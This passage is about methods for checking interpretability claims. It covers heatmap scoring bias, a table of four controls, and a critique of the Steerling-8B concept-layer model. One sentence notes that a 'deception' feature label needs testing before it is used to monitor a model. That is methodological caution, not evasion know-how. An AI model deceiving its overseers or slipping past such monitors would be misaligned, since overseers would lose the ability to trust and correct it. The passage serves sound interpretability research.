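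This defence is reasonable, but it sets a different standard that explanations also have to meet. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap describes one input and is little help in predicting how the model will behave on very different ones. An engineer might find the same fault by sorting the model's mistakes and looking for something they have in common. Explanations justify the extra work only if they suggest more real faults than this simpler search does. To test this, one could give two groups of engineers the same model and the same amount of time, show explanations to only one group, and count the faults that later experiments confirm.

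Scores that compare a heatmap with the location of a planted fault can favor maps that mark very little. Suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture. A map that marks the watermark and 200 other pixels has an average error of 0.02 per pixel, while a blank map has an error of only 0.01. The blank map scores better, although only the first map could lead an engineer to the watermark. A blank map is a useful control because it shows whether a score has this bias.

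In exploratory work, researchers can mistake a hypothesis for a finding before anyone has tested it. A label such as "deception" on an internal feature is at first a guess based on a few passages. If researchers later use the feature to monitor a model, they are treating the label as a claim about the model's behaviour, and it needs the same controls as any other such claim.

### Controls for a claim about an advanced model

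Four controls cover most of the failures above.

| Control | What it can expose | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled model | An explanation that comes from the data or the architecture | Repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights of the same size |
| Method without the model | An explanation that the method would produce anyway | Use random dictionary directions, or explanations written by someone else |
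| Intervention with a sham version | A label for something that has no effect, or an effect caused by the editing | Change the supposed cause, then repeat the edit without changing it |
| New cases | A pattern that exists only in the chosen examples | Write down predictions, then test them on a different collection of inputs |

These controls also apply when the explanation is part of the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They argue that explanations added after training are unreliable because nothing in training connects them to the computation. Software first labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model then learned to make its predictions through a layer that represents these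 concepts.

Because the parts of this layer add up, so do their effects on the output. If the final internal state is a sum of concept directions $e_k$ with strengths $c_k$, plus a remainder $r$, then the score for the next token $y$ is

$$\ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,(e_k\cdot w_y)+r\cdot w_y,$$

where $w_y$ contains the output weights for that token. The share of each concept is exact, with no need to estimate it. Training also taught the model what a missing token looks like, so removing part of the input does not confront it with something unfamiliar, which is a real advantage over most removal tests.

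As with layer-wise relevance propagation, however, an exact sum does not guarantee a meaningful explanation, and the concept names may be wrong. The layers below set the strength of "medical advice" for a given sentence, and that number may also carry other information that helps prediction. A model trained with the concept names shuffled would have an equally exact sum.

Madsen and colleagues do report interventions in which users amplify or suppress a concept and so change what the model writes. This is direct evidence that the concept's direction has an effect. They also used much smaller models to predict the full model's results. The predicted loss was within 0.11 units of the actual loss, and three of the four interpretability measures were close to their predicted values. This tests the measures on a new case, but not whether a given explanation is correct. They also compared models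 with and without the concept layer, and the reduction in performance from adding it did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The paper's opening summary of this evidence includes no scrambled model or model with shuffled concept names, and its claims come from the developer. The shuffled version would be the most informative addition. If it scored as well on the interpretability measures, those measures would be measuring the structure of the layer. If it scored much worse, and amplifying "medical advice" produced medical advice only in the correctly labelled model, that would be good evidence that the names describe what the concepts do. A sham intervention, which amplifies a random direction by the same amount, would test whether any equally strong change to the model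 has the same effect on the text.
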